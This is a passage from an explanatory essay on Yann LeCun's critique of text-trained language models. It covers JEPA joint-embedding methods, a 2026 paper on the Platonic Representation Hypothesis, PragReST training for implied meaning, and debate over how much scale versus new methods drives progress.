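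20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun rounds both totals to about 100 terabytes. In a September speech to computer vision researchers, translated in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he explained that the two megabytes a second come from about a million nerve fibres per eye, each carrying roughly a byte a second. Reading all the text would take one person about 400,000 years. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

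The multiplication is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Bytes measure the size of a signal, which can be very different from how much anyone could learn from it. By this measure, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens of text, or well over ten thousand novels. People born blind miss almost all of the 115 terabytes and still grow up with ordinary human intelligence, so the amount of visual data can't be what matters most. This doesn't prove that text is enough, because blind people can still touch and hear things.

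A child and a model also take in nearly the same amount of data, so the amount can't explain why the child is better at clearing a table and the model is better at algebra. LeCun's point about the kind of data is stronger. People write down only a narrow, abstract part of what they know, and they rarely mention, for example, that a cup stays where you put it.

Another objection is that the leading models no longer train on text alone. Many also learn from images, and GPT-6 Astra already matches people at judging where things are in a flat picture. LeCun could be right about text-only models, but his conclusion might not apply to the models people use.

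LeCun answers that machines still learn about the physical world far too slowly. A 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Companies have billions of hours of recorded driving, but none has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. One could object that the teenager has also spent 17 years watching things move. LeCun would presumably agree, since he thinks machines should also learn by watching first.

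IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun as saying in Seoul in October that understanding language has turned out to be easy for machines, while understanding the real world has not. If that is his view, the best-known advocate of new methods is mainly worried about perception and foresight, so people who complain that chatbots take them too literally can't simply use his argument.

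### Predicting a summary of the next frame

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. If a camera is pointed at a chair in the corner of a room, a system that predicts the next frame pixel by pixel must guess whether somebody is about to walk in and how the light will flicker, because the current frame doesn't contain that information. A JEPA's encoder turns each frame into a vector, and the JEPA predicts the next frame's vector instead of its pixels. The encoder can then leave out the flicker and keep the position of the chair.

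In its simplest form, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

L(f) = E[d(f(x), f(x′))] + Ω(f)

Here f is the encoder, x and x′ are two inputs that the developers treat as views of the same thing, d is the distance between their vectors, and E is the average over all such pairs. With only the first term, the encoder could reduce every distance to zero by giving every input the same vector, which researchers call collapse. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that a collapsed system has no prediction error, although it can predict words only from how common they are overall. The term Ω prevents collapse by penalising vectors that are too alike.

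Text may not need this method. Litman (2026) explains in *The Annotated JEPA* that LeCun designed it for images and video, where predicting every pixel wastes effort on irrelevant detail. Language is already a compressed description of the world, so predicting text doesn't waste effort in the same way.

### Two captions of one photo

LeCun and Randall Balestriero nevertheless applied the method to text in a paper posted on October 29, 2026. The paper starts from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 after noticing that vision models and language models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. For example, if a vision model places photos of dogs close to photos of wolves, a language model tends to do the same with the captions. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, calls the hypothesis highly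 influential but somewhat controversial, because researchers have argued in many later papers that it doesn't always hold.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove a version of it for JEPAs. Let z be a state of the world, g₁(z) a photo of it and g₂(z) a caption. Under ideal conditions, an image encoder f₁ and a text encoder f₂ that never see each other's data will satisfy

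f₁(g₁(z)) = Q f₂(g₂(z))

for every z, where Q is a single rotation. The two encoders are then like two maps of the same town printed at different angles.

The proof requires both encoders to learn from pairs that connect the same states of the world. Two people might describe one photo as "a dog runs on the beach" and "a puppy plays by the sea". Balestriero and LeCun call such a pair good views, because the captions share only the scene. Two copies of one caption with different words hidden are bad views, because they also share the author's phrasing. The encoder may then use part of its vector for phrasing, which has no counterpart in a photo.

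They also show that next-token prediction has a similar mathematical form, where the pair is the beginning of a document and its next token. They class it as a method with bad views because both parts of the pair come from the same author. They admit that the step from this result to a prediction about language models is informal, so they tested the prediction.

The test used 1,024 captioned images. For each one, the researchers found the ten nearest images according to DINOv2, a vision model, and the ten nearest captions according to a text model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. They trained their own text models on the text accompanying 940 million web images.

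| Text model | Parameters | Average matches out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Good views | 109 million | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 1.54 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 1.51 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 1.11 |
| Bad views, same texts | 109 million | 0.88 |
| Chance | | 0.1 |

With good views, a model needed 21.6 million training samples to do about as well as next-token prediction did with 900 million, about 42 times as many. In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave a next-token model two captions of the same photo together. This hardly helped, so training data that revealed which captions belonged together wasn't enough unless the training method used that information.

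This is good evidence for part of the case for new methods. With the same text and network size, the training objective changed how closely a text model's representation of the world resembled a vision model's. The small model also beat one about 660 times its size.

### Where the captions came from

The comparison with the much larger models is weaker than it looks. The text model was trained without images, but it learned from three texts per web image, and an image captioning system had written two of them. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced the system's captions with a paraphrase of the image's original text, the score in a smaller run fell from 1.07 matches to 0.60. They call this the main caveat, but it doesn't affect the comparison with next-token prediction on the same texts.

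The result also depended on a training setting. A run with a different value scored only 1.21, and the researchers then kept the original value for the other runs. The average of all four runs was still 1.68. The language models in the table date from 2024. Even the top scorer shared fewer than two out of ten neighbours with the vision model.

For chatbots, a bigger limitation is that the main tests don't check whether a model understands what people want. Training on good views may even be counterproductive, because it teaches the model to ignore wording. Ignoring wording makes sense when matching captions to a picture of a dog on a beach, but in conversation the wording often carries the speaker's intention. In Grice's example, a teacher implies that a pupil is bad at philosophy by praising only his English. Balestriero and LeCun call wording a nuisance only for matching text with images,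 so the problem remains open for conversation.

To apply the method to intentions, researchers would need pairs of remarks that mean the same thing in context, such as "I have to work" and "I'm not coming to your party". But someone would first have to work out what each speaker meant, which is the problem the method was supposed to solve.

The proof also doesn't cover the kind of JEPA that LeCun wants for planning, which predicts what will happen after a particular action. So of the four premises, the claim that another method removes the cause has the least support so far. The October paper makes it plausible that joint embedding could help with perception, but it doesn't show an improvement in any of the other abilities that critics find lacking.

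Developers can also combine the two methods. *ER-JEPA* (2026) builds on a system that adds a joint-embedding objective to ordinary next-token prediction. *ULME* (2026) trains language models with a related objective, and on a test of finding relevant documents it beat a rival method by 0.7 points with 1.7 billion parameters, 0.8 with 4 billion and 1.2 with 8 billion. The differences are small, but they suggest that a new method can help more in a larger model. Even Balestriero and LeCun used a language model to write the sentences in their best image captioner.

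### The case for carrying on

Defenders of the present approach can point to how fast it is improving. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply in only about a year, without a move away from language models.

Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder, also argued in a 2023 interview that a system can predict the next token very well only if it understands the reality that produced the text. To predict what Sam will write back to Rosa, for example, it helps to know whether Sam wants to have lunch with her. If Sutskever is right, training a model to predict text pushes it to learn about intentions.

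But training most strongly corrects mistakes that are common or heavily penalized. The network trained on taxi rides performed well enough with a map full of impossible streets, because ordinary rides seldom exposed its mistakes. A model can likewise learn that people who decline lunch usually suggest another day, and do well on most emails without working out what Rosa wants.

Better evidence would come from reducing one of the reported problems without changing the kind of model. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this with literal reading in *PRAGREST*. Their method teaches a model to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker could have said. For example, Juan would probably have answered "I'd love to" if he had wanted to come to the party, but he mentioned work, so he probably isn't coming.

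The model produces its own training material. These are the steps for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters:

1. It writes questions about implied meaning on topics such as meal preparation, along with the correct answers. This produced 6,000 usable questions.
2. It judges whether each question is any good. The researchers take the probability that it says "yes" minus the probability that it says "no", and keep the better half.
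3. It answers the remaining 3,000 questions with an instruction to compare what the speaker said with the alternatives. The model then checks its answers, and 2,816 of them pass.
4. It trains on nearly all of those answers without seeing the instruction, so that it learns to make the comparison unprompted.
5. It practises on the harder questions through reinforcement learning, with the same model scoring its answers.

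The researchers then tried it on four existing tests. The table covers the three that they scored by percentage correct. Its second column of scores comes from the same training with a general instruction to think about what the speaker meant.

| Percentage correct | Before | General instruction | Comparing alternatives | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega, several kinds of implied meaning | 81.7 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
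| Ludwig, replies like Juan's | 82.7 | 84.3 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| MetoQA, names that stand for something else | 71.8 | 76.2 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

The average gain on these three tests was 5.5 points, which brought a fairly small model about level with people. On the fourth test, AltPrag, the model had to explain an implied meaning in its own words, and its score, as marked by GPT-4.1, rose from 7.78 to 8.14. Its scores in mathematics and general knowledge stayed about the same or improved. The general instruction alone raised the three-test average by 3.0 points, so more than half of the gain came from practising on this kind of question, although Park and colleagues mainly credit the comparison with alternatives.

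This counts against the idea that literal reading comes from the network's design. The design didn't change, people added no new information, and the model could already produce most of the right answers when prompted. It seems to have needed practice in using an ability it had. But the tests contain short English exchanges, most with one accepted answer, and they can't show whether the trained model would be better to talk to in a real conversation.

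The training also reduced only one kind of mistake, missing an implied meaning. In an analysis of wrong answers on PragMega, literal readings fell from 30 to 15 and missed intentions from 40 to 22, but unsupported inferences didn't fall. Teaching a model to look for hidden meanings doesn't teach it to recognize when there are none, as when someone is just offering to carry the shopping.

### Why intentions are hard to reward

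The weakest part of PragReST is its marking. When Park and colleagues reviewed 100 answers by hand, the model's judgment matched the human consensus on 80. In mathematics, a program like Lean can check proofs with almost no mistakes, so its scores are reliable for training. If a judge is wrong one time in five, long practice may teach a model to make the same mistakes as the judge.

A better judge would help, but it would not remove all of the difficulty. Only Rosa knows whether she wants another lunch with Sam, and she may not have decided. Her message can be read in several ways, and a detail that nobody mentioned could make a less likely one correct. The consequences may also come too late to be useful for training, as with the fourth-floor flat.

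Researchers can sometimes get around this by giving the speaker a definite goal in advance. In the block-building experiments, Pia and Lisa each had a particular structure in mind, so a program could check whether the model had built it. The same idea could work with simulated customers or drivers. But a model trained this way learns what simulated people mean, and they may be much more consistent than real people.

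In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right about the chasm, rapid progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how soon models will judge intentions well.

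Both sides can explain why models do better at code and mathematics than at other tasks, so this difference doesn't show what causes the gaps. Defenders of the present approach can say that models improve wherever developers find a way to reward them. LeCun says that code and mathematics consist of predictable sequences, while most of what happens in the real world is far less predictable.

Counting is a useful test case because it is visual and has a checkable answer. Developers can generate many pictures of five-legged dogs and reward a model for answering "five". If a lack of good rewards explained every gap, counting should have been one of the easiest to close, but GPT-6 Astra still counts much less well than people. This is some evidence for LeCun's view, unless developers haven't tried very hard. The reward explanation looks stronger for intentions, since even PragReST's unreliable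 judge produced a clear improvement.

### Scale and method together

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the growth in models' capabilities in recent years has come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same amount of computation. This is a reason to doubt that the choice is between scale and method. Kaplan also wrote that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art.

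A common rule of thumb gives a sense of that number. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and token, so

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 30 trillion tokens) ≈ 560 billion parameters

That is about three times the size of GPT-3. The calculation doesn't describe any actual Claude model and leaves out reinforcement learning, but it suggests that size can't account for most of the difference between GPT-3 and Anthropic's models of 2026.

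Both sides can use Kaplan's statement. LeCun can say that better methods mattered most all along, and Anthropic can reply that it found those methods without giving up language models. Kaplan also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers need a lot of it to find out which ideas work. If so, a company that stopped adding computation would probably find new methods more slowly too.

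Kaplan adds that public estimates of how much computation went into Claude models have typically been too high. People outside the companies who tried to measure how much scale was helping have therefore often started with the wrong figures.
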